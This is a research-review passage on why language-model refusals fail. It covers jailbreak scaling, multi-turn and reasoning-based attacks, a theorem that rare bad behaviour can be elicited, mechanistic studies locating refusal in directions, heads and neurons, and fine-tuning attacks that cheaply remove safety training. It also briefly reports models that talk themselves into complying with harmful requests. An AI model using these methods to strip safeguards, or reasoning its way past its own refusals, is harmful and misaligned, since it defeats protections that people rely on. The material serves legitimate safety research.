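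Researchers disagree about how success grows with more attempts. The original work fitted a power law, but *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean one and attributes part of the apparent pattern to small test sets. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that many requests never succeeded in 100 attempts, while some succeeded nearly every time. It therefore added a share p₀ of requests that never succeed to an existing formula:

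ASR(N) = (1 − p₀) · [1 − B(a, b + N) / B(a, b)]

N is the number of attempts, and the Beta function B, with fitted parameters a and b, describes how the chance of success varies among the remaining requests. Even this formula fitted poorly, because the requests fell into two groups that one smooth distribution could not represent. Extrapolating from 100 attempts to many thousands is therefore risky.

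Some jailbreaks start with innocent messages and approach the prohibited subject over several turns. Each message asks for only a little more than the model has already given, so the model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation competes with its tendency to refuse. Safety training on single requests may also prepare the model poorly for such conversations. Shida and colleagues cite a success rate above 70% for the best-known attack of this kind, from 2024. In 2026, Trajectory Labs exploited a related weakness by hiding its overall aim from Fable 5.1.

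### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might help them recognise a harmful request behind unusual wording. In the first large test of this idea, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them on the attacks. On tasks with a clear rule, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring an inserted instruction, attack success usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. Forty human testers needed 11.0 attempts per successful attack on o1-preview at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest.

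More reasoning can help a model apply a clear policy, but it helped much less when the policy was vague. An automated attacker that could reword harmful requests freely soon succeeded at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which still counted answers as harmful after the attacker had removed the harmful intent from the requests, even though the policy often allowed those answers. With many-shot attacks, success stayed below 5% on the original requests but reached 25% on a set of reworded requests, many of them ambiguous.

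*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning protects a model more when the parts of an attacked input resemble its training data. If so, it helps least where mismatched generalisation is worst. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that extra reasoning made small open models more robust to prompt injection and attempts to extract secrets, but that longer reasoning made them less robust if attackers could read it.

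Reasoning can also weaken refusals directly. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave the open model s1-32B 100 harmful requests. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning short, 51% at its natural length and 80% when they encouraged longer reasoning. An attack that exploits long stretches of harmless reasoning then succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests with four commercial models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers argue that the harmful request becomes a small part of what the model attends to, which weakens an internal signal for refusal. On GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 72%, 76% and 68% of requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, but with 50 requests per setting, those differences are too small to interpret.

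Refusals can fail without an attacker. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training on ordinary reasoning problems, used their own reasoning to justify answering harmful requests. A small amount of training on safety reasoning largely fixed the problem.

The strongest doubt about whether models deliberate over refusals at all comes from Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open-weight models at the first token of reasoning. It ranked a reply that would end in refusal above one that would end in compliance 84% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then cut the reasoning off at various points and had each model finish it several times. If a share q of the resulting replies are refusals, the measure

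4q(1 − q)

is 1 for an even split and 0 for complete agreement. It was already below 0.2 after a fifth of the reasoning, which corresponds to about 95% agreement. Later passages that seemed to weigh the request rarely changed the outcome.

Turning reasoning on left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the decision changed, three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. The tests used open models and prompts without an elaborate attack, so the results don't contradict the gains that Zaremba and colleagues measured on clear rules. But they suggest that longer reasoning by itself does little to fix either of the causes Wei and colleagues identified.

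### An impossibility argument

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) give a more general reason to expect jailbreaks. They prove that, under certain assumptions, for any bad behaviour that training has made rare but not removed, there is a prompt that can bring it out. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and consider the average score of a model's next sentence after a given prompt.

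The argument starts by treating the model as a mixture of behaviours:

P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

P(s) is the probability the model gives to a text s. The model has a badly behaved component, P₋, and a well-behaved component, P₊, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Good safety training makes α tiny. The argument also requires P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt, meaning that its average score never exceeds some negative number γ.

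The next premise is that the two components remain distinguishable. Take a text s of any length that is typical of P₋, and let t be the sentence with which P₋ continues it. On average, P₋ must find t more probable than P₊ does, by a fixed margin β:

E[log(P₋(t | s) / P₊(t | s))] > β

It follows that a prompt can shift the weight between the components. After the model has read s, the odds of the bad component against the good one are

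(α / (1 − α)) · (P₋(s) / P₊(s))

This is Bayes' rule. A sentence that is much more typical of P₋ counts as evidence for P₋, and on average each such sentence multiplies the odds by at least e^β, in the sense that their logarithm grows by at least β. However small α is, enough sentences will make the bad component dominate. The theorem states that for any ε > 0 there is a prompt of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

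sentences after which the model's average score is below γ + ε. In words, the prompt gets longer as the bad behaviour gets rarer, but only logarithmically, and it gets shorter as the behaviour becomes more distinctive.

Wolf and colleagues estimated log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20 for Meta's Llama models. With log(1/α) = 18, the bad component has a weight of about one in 66 million. If β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.3, so five sentences would be enough. Making the behaviour a thousand times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences.

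Other defences give similarly limited protection in this framework. Picking the best of n replies adds (log n)/β sentences to the attack prompt needed, and fixed safety instructions at the start of the prompt add an amount roughly proportional to their length. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies strengthen P₊, so the user needs more text overall. Gradual conversations may reduce this effect by avoiding refusals, which would strengthen P₊.

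### How far the premises hold

Any probability distribution can be written as a mixture, so a model can always be split into two components. But the theorem also requires one component, P₋, to behave badly on every prompt, which is a harder condition to meet. A model that would help with a dangerous chemistry question may behave well on everything else. Wolf and colleagues found that internal representations of good and bad statements form separate clusters. This suggests that real models may decompose in the required way, but they leave the question open.

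Distinguishability could fail if P₊ adapted to the prompt and began to write like P₋, and the formula for the length would then no longer apply. This would hardly help a defender, because the supposedly well-behaved component would itself be behaving badly. The larger problem is that nobody can extract the true components to measure them. As a stand-in for P₋, the researchers used a copy of Llama 2 13B fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour. They predicted that about three sentences would make the original model show it too, and it did so at roughly that length. But the behaviours they tested were expressing disagreeable attitudes and opposing immigration, which are much easier to bring out than expert help with a crime.

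The same experiments suggested that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer (a smaller α) but also more distinctive (a larger β). The estimated β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the base model. If this pattern is general, the larger β offsets some of the protection from the smaller α. The paper presents this as a conjecture.

The shift in weight is the least doubtful step in the argument. Given the mixture, it follows from the rules of probability and assumes nothing about how the model works inside. The prompt must be long enough to cause the shift, but limiting prompts to a few sentences would make most products useless. The theorem does not cover external classifiers that block the model's reply, or whether the bad sentence would be useful to the person who asked.

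Even if every premise holds, the theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. The proof finds one by drawing text from P₋, which an attacker with chat access cannot do directly. Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ would work, but not how many attempts an attacker who can't draw from P₋ would need. Only experiments can measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, and defenders can make it harder without contradicting the theorem.

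The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour whose probability is exactly zero, because log(1/α) is then infinite. Ordinary training is unlikely to reduce a probability to zero, because language models normally give every token some probability, however small, and the penalty for drifting from the earlier model discourages removing any behaviour completely. Testing can't confirm that a probability is zero. The requests in *Depth, Not Breadth* that never succeeded in 100 attempts may have no chance of succeeding, but 100 independent failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 3.6% per attempt. The bad components in Wolf and colleagues' estimates are millions of times rarer than that.

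## Where refusal is located inside a model

Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not depend on how a model produces a refusal. Researchers who have a model's weights can study the mechanism directly, by measuring what safety training changed and by altering the model's computation while it runs. They have traced refusal to the opening words of the reply, to certain directions in the model's internal activity, and to small groups of weights. These accounts overlap more than they conflict, but the evidence for them varies in quality. Nearly all of it comes from open-weight models much smaller than today's leading ones.

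### Shallow refusal

A refusal is shallow if it depends mostly on the first few words of the reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and, at every token of each answer, measured how far the chat model's predictions differed from those of its base model. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which at position k is

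D_k = Σ_v π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) · log(π_aligned(v | x, y_<k) / π_base(v | x, y_<k))

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the sum covers every possible next token v. D_k is zero where safety training left the predictions unchanged, and it is larger where training changed them more. In both models, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were similar to the base model's.

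The divergence only describes a difference between two models, so Qi and colleagues also forced the base models, which had no safety training, to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. A model can therefore look fairly safe after learning little more than how to start a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to these harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. When the researchers instead forced it to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens.

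An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request cooperatively 1% of the time, and 90% of those replies go on to give a harmful answer. Ignoring harmful answers that start in any other way,

P(harm) = P(cooperative opening) × P(harmful continuation | cooperative opening)

which is 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.9%. The model would look safe in an ordinary test. An attack that raises the chance of a cooperative opening to 95% raises harm to 85.5%, without changing how the model continues. If training had cut the chance of a harmful continuation to 5%, harm under the same attack would stay at 4.75%.

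Ordinary training rarely reaches that far into the reply. Supervised fine-tuning data contains almost no replies that begin harmfully and then refuse, because people who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores replies the model itself has written. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model rarely produces harmful continuations, so training rarely penalises them.

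Shallow refusal helps explain several kinds of jailbreak. Attackers who optimise a suffix usually aim only to make a cooperative opening likely, and repeated sampling sometimes produces one by chance. Possible remedies include training models to refuse partway through a reply and limiting how far later fine-tuning can change the opening tokens. The depth of refusal also depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that one form of preference training suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form.

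Some newer models are still vulnerable to a forced opening. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, reports that a forced opening cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. These figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which can overstate an attack's success. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, a further check found coherent harmful content in 94% of the non-refusing replies.

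### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations, and one can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the activations of chat models just before they began to reply and took a difference of averages:

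r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The refusal direction distinguishes a model's activations on harmful requests from its activations on harmless ones. This alone doesn't show that the direction causes refusal, since the two kinds of request differ in many ways. The causal evidence comes from two interventions on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the activations made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stop refusing. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

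Removing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model from each of five families, accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

The models must therefore still be able to write the harmful answers, and their refusals must depend on something separable from that ability. The same is true of at least some models protected against tampering. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that removing the direction brought back harmful answers in models with either of two such protections, though much less often with one of them.

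Refusal may not depend on this direction alone. With the direction removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests when the prompt left out Meta's default safety instructions, but only 22.6% when it included them. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Some other part of these models could evidently still turn the instructions into refusals. In the Qwen models, the default instructions made little difference.

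Arditi and colleagues also caution that the "refusal direction" is named for its effect. It might represent harm or danger, or something people have no word for. They add that the result may not hold for larger proprietary models. Researchers have since used the method on newer open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026).

### One direction or several

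An average over many harmful requests can yield only one direction, even if a model has several. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for any direction that met two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests while leaving its harmless replies unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone here is the set of all combinations

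λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all 0

where b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another. All the models had cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Directions at right angles can still belong to one mechanism, because later layers can mix them. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one direction also weakened another at right angles to it in later layers. The researchers therefore required that removing one direction leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this stricter test, and removing four or more of them together prevented refusals more often than removing the original single direction.

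These results are causal, but a search for directions that control refusal may find some that the model doesn't normally use. Wollschläger and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that an optimised suffix could suppress one of the independent directions, and that such suffixes succeeded 36% of the time. Inputs can therefore affect that direction, though perhaps only unusual ones can. They also note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have hidden differences between mechanisms.

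Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, though the style of the refusal varied.

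Removing the safety direction had a more selective effect. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. This could explain why refusal looked so simple in 2024. One direction is enough to make a model refuse, and removing one is enough to eliminate most safety refusals, even if refusals do not all share a single mechanism.

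### Recognising harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that recognising harm and refusing are distinct. They found a direction for harmfulness at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal direction at the formatting tokens that follow the request and mark the start of the model's turn. If the refusal direction represented harm instead, a jailbreak that suppresses it might work by making the request look harmless to the model.

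Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. Their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

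The change to "Certainly" is good causal evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than produce refusal words. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because a direction that only made negative words more likely would give the same result, whatever happened to the model's judgement of harm. In reply to a reader's question, the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way.

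If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack can stop it from refusing a request that it still recognises as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that some jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without suppressing the harm signal, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes how it classifies them internally.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, studied this in more detail in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers and far apart in the late ones, a pattern that recurred in five model families. Successful role-play prompts left the harm signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, and requests disguised as code weakened both. Requests reworded by a second model weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. The target model answered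 them anyway, which is hard to explain if the refusal direction alone decides the outcome. For the role-play and reworded prompts, both signals became strong during the reply, too late to stop it. These signals were measured during successful attacks, and the measurements don't prove that the changes caused the success.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also found signs of harm recognition deep in harmful replies. These signs were much clearer at formatting tokens inserted into the reply than at the words the model had generated. A model may therefore carry information about harm without using it to choose its next word.

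### Continuing a text against refusing

Forcing a model to begin its reply cooperatively is a useful test of the gap between recognising harm and refusing, because it cannot change how the model has processed the request. In the models studied here, later tokens have no effect on the activations of earlier ones, so Kwon doesn't count the intact harm signal as a discovery. The scores of the requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under this attack are more informative. They averaged 0.975 on a harm classifier that read the model's activations, about the same as the requests it normally refused (0.966), so weak recognition of harm does not explain why it complied.

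Kwon then looked for the point in the reply where refusal failed. Strengthening the harm direction during the first half of a short reply restored refusal for 42% of harmful requests, about the same as strengthening it throughout (41%). Strengthening it only in the second half restored refusal for 6%, even at double strength. In a separate comparison on new requests, adding a random direction of equal size restored refusal for 13%, so part of any such effect comes from disturbing the model in general.

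Another experiment blocked the early part of the reply from drawing on the forced opening, and refusals rose by 21 points. The same block in a base model without safety training cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while an equally large block elsewhere had no effect. So the opening seems to work mainly through a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, which exists before any safety training. Kwon found a small additional effect specific to safety-trained models, but could not determine whether it came from active suppression of refusal.

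In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced a similar conflict to individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under a jailbreak that leads the model to continue a harmful text instead of answering a request. To find the heads involved, they swapped one head's activations at a time between a run that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance. Most swaps had little effect. Switching off some of the heads that mattered, which the researchers called safety heads, made the attack succeed more often, while switching off others, which they called continuation heads, made it succeed less often.

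The labels describe only the effect of switching a head off, so the researchers also tried amplifying heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this changed attack success rates as follows:

| Test set | No change | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

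This is strong causal evidence that a few heads can change whether this model refuses. In a related experiment, a defence that strengthened the safety heads relative to the continuation heads lowered attack success on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%. Using random heads lowered it only to 24%. However, the study covers one kind of jailbreak and replies of at most 32 tokens, which are too short to show how useful a full answer would be.

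The safety heads also had different functions in the two models. Switching them off in Llama lowered the share of harmful requests that the model identified as harmful from 89.0% to 51.5%, so they seem to contribute to recognition. Switching them off in Qwen left the share at 97.1%, but amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model began to refuse the requests instead of classifying them correctly. The competition may occur in many models, even if its parts differ between them.

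### A small share of the weights

Other researchers have looked for refusal in the weights. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boyi Wei and colleagues (not the team that wrote *Jailbroken*), which found that removing a small set of neurons or ranks could weaken safety behaviour while preserving useful abilities. A neuron is one of the small units inside a layer. Ranks are the simple pieces that add up to a full weight matrix, each the product of one column and one row. This finding fits well with the refusal direction, because subtracting one such piece from each relevant matrix has exactly the same effect as removing the direction from the activations.

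Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) later put the number of safety-critical neurons at a few thousand in *Addition by Subtraction*. They say in one place that removing these neurons has a negligible effect on general ability, but elsewhere acknowledge some loss on unrelated tasks, so the neurons probably aren't involved only in safety.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tested whether refusal has to be this concentrated. They gradually disabled the safety-critical neurons of four models from Google, Meta and Alibaba while training the models to keep refusing, so that other neurons had to take over. Attacks that remove neurons then worked much less well, even when they removed three times as many. Removing the refusal direction and many ordinary jailbreaks also became less effective. Concentrated refusal therefore seems to result from the usual training methods, and a model can learn to refuse in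 a more distributed way. The training also strengthened refusals in general, which may account for part of the improvement.

### How the accounts fit together

| Account | Causal evidence | Correlational evidence | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow refusal | Forcing the opening of a reply | Divergence from the base model at each token | Llama 2 and Gemma (7B); later models up to 14B |
| Refusal directions | Removing or adding directions | Differences between average activations | 13 chat models up to 72B; later Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 |
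| Separate recognition of harm | Adding the harmfulness direction | Signal strengths during jailbreaks | Mostly Llama and Qwen models of 7B to 8B |
| Continuation against refusal | Switching off or amplifying heads; blocking the influence of the opening | Harm scores of the requests answered | Llama 2 (7B), Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B) |
| Sparse weights | Removing neurons or ranks | Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts | Small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models |

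Even causal evidence needs careful controls. In one of Kwon's tests, replacing the model's internal state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful requests restored refusal completely, but so did an average state from harmless requests. The intervention had broken the model's connection to the forced opening. Without the second test, the first result would have looked like proof of a mechanism for detecting harm.

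Most of the findings are compatible because they describe the same process at different levels. Researchers usually measure the refusal direction just before the reply begins, where it would affect the opening words. Arditi and colleagues found that certain attention heads in one small model contribute most to this direction. A successful jailbreak suffix drew those heads' attention away from the harmful request, and the refusal signal fell to about the level seen with a harmless request. They examined only one suffix, so this result illustrates how the levels may connect.

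The accounts lead to different predictions about how much an attacker gains by controlling the first few words. Kuo and colleagues tried forcing the opening and removing the refusal direction on an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Forcing the opening raised attack success on three test sets by only 4 to 7 percentage points, to between 10% and 20%. Removing the direction raised it to between 85% and 97%. The comparison favours removal, because the researchers tried one simple opening but counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the removal worked. Even so, the forced opening should have done much better if this model's refusals depended only on its first few words. Its refusals appear to depend less on those words than Llama-2-7B-Chat's do, but someone with access to the weights can still remove most of them.

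## Fine-tuning attacks that remove refusals

Fine-tuning attacks use further training to weaken or replace a model's refusals or other safe behaviour. The attacker needs either a copy of the weights or an account with a fine-tuning service. A model can also lose its refusals without an attacker, when a customer fine-tunes it for an ordinary purpose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safety alignment drift" for any significant departure from a model's original safety policy that appears after fine-tuning and needs no special trigger.

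Three kinds of training data can weaken refusals. Openly harmful data pairs prohibited requests with answers that comply. A second kind looks harmless to a reader or a classifier, but someone chose it because it weakens refusals. The third is ordinary data, such as a collection of general questions and answers, that weakens refusals by accident. A provider that screens uploads has a fair chance of spotting openly harmful data but will find very few signs of a problem in the other two kinds.

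Fine-tuning that only removes refusals leaves a model with the knowledge and abilities it already had. Fine-tuning on expert answers might also teach it something new, and counting refusals doesn't show whether the model learned anything. If an attack removes only refusals, a developer deciding whether to release a model can estimate the worst case in advance by measuring what the model knows.

### The first results

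Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines, then tested both models on 330 prohibited requests from 11 categories in OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5 before and after training.

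| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 harmless-looking examples (highest of several runs) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, an ordinary public dataset | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another ordinary dataset | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

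Training on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five gradient steps for Llama 2. None of the test requests appeared in the training data, so the models had not just memorised answers.

The harmless-looking examples strengthened the models' general tendency to obey, which many jailbreaks also exploit. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples. Each comparison used the same system prompt before and after training, so the prompt alone can't explain the change.

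The ordinary datasets did less damage, but the damage was unintended. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst-affected categories, perhaps because the original safety training had covered them less well. Training more aggressively than the official guidelines recommend generally increased the damage, but training for longer did not always do so.

In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that a model's size did not protect it. They spent less than $200, used one graphics card and changed the model only through a LoRA correction. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while the altered one refused 5. The altered model also answered most of a further 103 requests about copyright, which the training data had not covered. For comparison,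 a simple jailbreak left the original Llama 2-Chat models refusing 35% to 55% of the time on another test.

Scores on two tests of general knowledge and common sense rose by one percentage point each, so the model had lost its refusals with apparently little harm to its other abilities. However, the main tests counted refusals and did not grade how useful the harmful answers were.

According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing a model's safety training took hundreds of hours of graphics-card time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. For Llama 3, it took one minute for the 8-billion-parameter version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter version. The resulting changes to the model fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes, so one competent person can make the file and share it with anyone who has a copy of the model.

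### Supervised and reinforcement training compared

Nearly all of this early work used supervised fine-tuning, which needs an example answer for every request. Reinforcement learning needs only the requests and a program that scores the model's own replies. Developers use it to strengthen refusals, but it weakens them if the score rewards compliance.

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that reinforcement training on a single, fairly mild request made 15 open-weight models comply with harmful requests. The models came from six developers or families, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen series, and none had more than 20 billion parameters. In GPT-OSS-20B, the effect spread to every category of a standard safety test. The training request had no answer attached and contained almost no information about chemistry or hacking, so the models' later answers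 must have come almost entirely from what they had learned before.

The fullest comparison of the two methods comes from Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *TOKEN BUNCHER*. They trained three small models on the same harmful requests with roughly the same computing time, and tried supervised training at three strengths. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were as follows:

| Training | Unsafe replies to harmful requests | School mathematics | Hazardous-knowledge questions with malicious wording |
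|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, gentlest | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, middle | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reinforcement | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Supervised training left the attacker with either a model that still often refused or one that was much worse at mathematics. Reinforcement training avoided this trade-off. The trade-off was milder on Ministral-8B, another of the three models, where even the gentlest supervised training raised the share of unsafe replies to 69.0% without lowering the mathematics score.

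The training supplied no answers, and the original model's 15% probably reflects refusals more than ignorance, so the rise in the last column is not good evidence of a gain in dangerous knowledge. Feng and colleagues describe the risk as one of growing harmful capability, and reinforcement training can make a model better at using what it knows, but these figures can't separate that effect from the end of refusals. Feng and colleagues add that OpenAI used reinforcement training on its own open-weight gpt-oss models to estimate the most harm they could do.

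Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, compared the effects of supervised training, reinforcement training and direct removal of the refusal direction from the weights, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods produced models that scored close to the maximum for harmful compliance. In Llama, supervised training reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 76.9% to 2.4%, and on a programming test from 68.3% to zero. The other two methods left both scores within two percentage points of the original.

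A stricter test counted only replies that complied and passed a check on their content. By that measure, the supervised Llama model succeeded on 30.9% of harmful requests and the reinforcement-trained one on 66.4%, compared with 21.8% for the original. A model can therefore have a near-perfect compliance score and still be fairly useless. The reinforcement-trained models had a different defect. They agreed to nearly everything, and the Llama version made up answers to 97.0% of questions about things that do not exist, up from 16.0%.

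When asked to judge harmful requests instead of answering them, the reinforcement-trained models still rated them as violations that deserved a refusal, while the supervised models mostly lost this judgement. The researchers therefore expected a reminder to consider safety to help the reinforcement-trained models far more. In Qwen, the reminder cut the harmfulness score from 5.0 to 1.0 after reinforcement training, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 after supervised training. The expectation failed in Llama, where the score fell to 2.7 after reinforcement training and 2.5 after supervised training, so the supervised model responded at least as well.

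Kabir and Tiganj's whole comparison warrants caution because they had to train the supervised models for longer to reach similar compliance, did not match the other settings, and report no repeat runs. Some of the damage they attribute to supervised training may come from how they applied it. The overall pattern is more believable because it agrees with the results of Feng and colleagues, who matched computing time and tried several strengths.

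Methods within these types also differ. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared four supervised and two preference-based methods on four models. Odds ratio preference optimisation, which combines imitating good replies and comparing pairs of replies in one objective, removed safe behaviour most effectively. Direct preference optimisation was best at restoring it, but made the model somewhat less useful. Some models were more resistant than others, and traces of earlier rounds remained after repeated removal and repair.

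### Ordinary data and newer models

The accidental losses of 2023 do not appear everywhere. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned two Llama 3 models and a Qwen3 model, with three to eight billion parameters, on different kinds of data. On a five-point scale where 1 is a clear refusal, average harmfulness on one standard test came to:

- 4.59 to 4.74 after openly harmful data
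- 2.08 to 2.82 after harmless-looking data designed to weaken refusals
- 1.00 to 1.13 after a cleaned version of Alpaca

Fine-tuning on ordinary data barely changed the models. Harmless-looking data of the kind that had worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo also had little effect, with scores of 1.00 to 1.26, although the two studies may have tested their models under different standing instructions. Better safety training or cleaner data could explain the improvement, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

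In their own tests, Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on purely benign examples could still accidentally compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions. The effects of the attacks they tried depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. A business that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on results from a different one.

A business that fine-tunes a model may not notice that it has become harmful. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, mixed increasing shares of harmful examples into the data for a simple classification task. The model became more harmful as the share grew, but its accuracy on the task barely changed, so someone who checked only its accuracy would miss the problem.

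The measured size of an accidental loss of refusals also depends on how researchers count it, as the success of a jailbreak does. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) tracked models during training on Alpaca and found that they complied with harmful requests more often than they produced harmful content, because some replies neither refused nor contained anything dangerous. Similarly, in one of Wang and colleagues' runs, 94% of replies contained no refusal phrase, but the average harmfulness score was only 2.47 out of 5.

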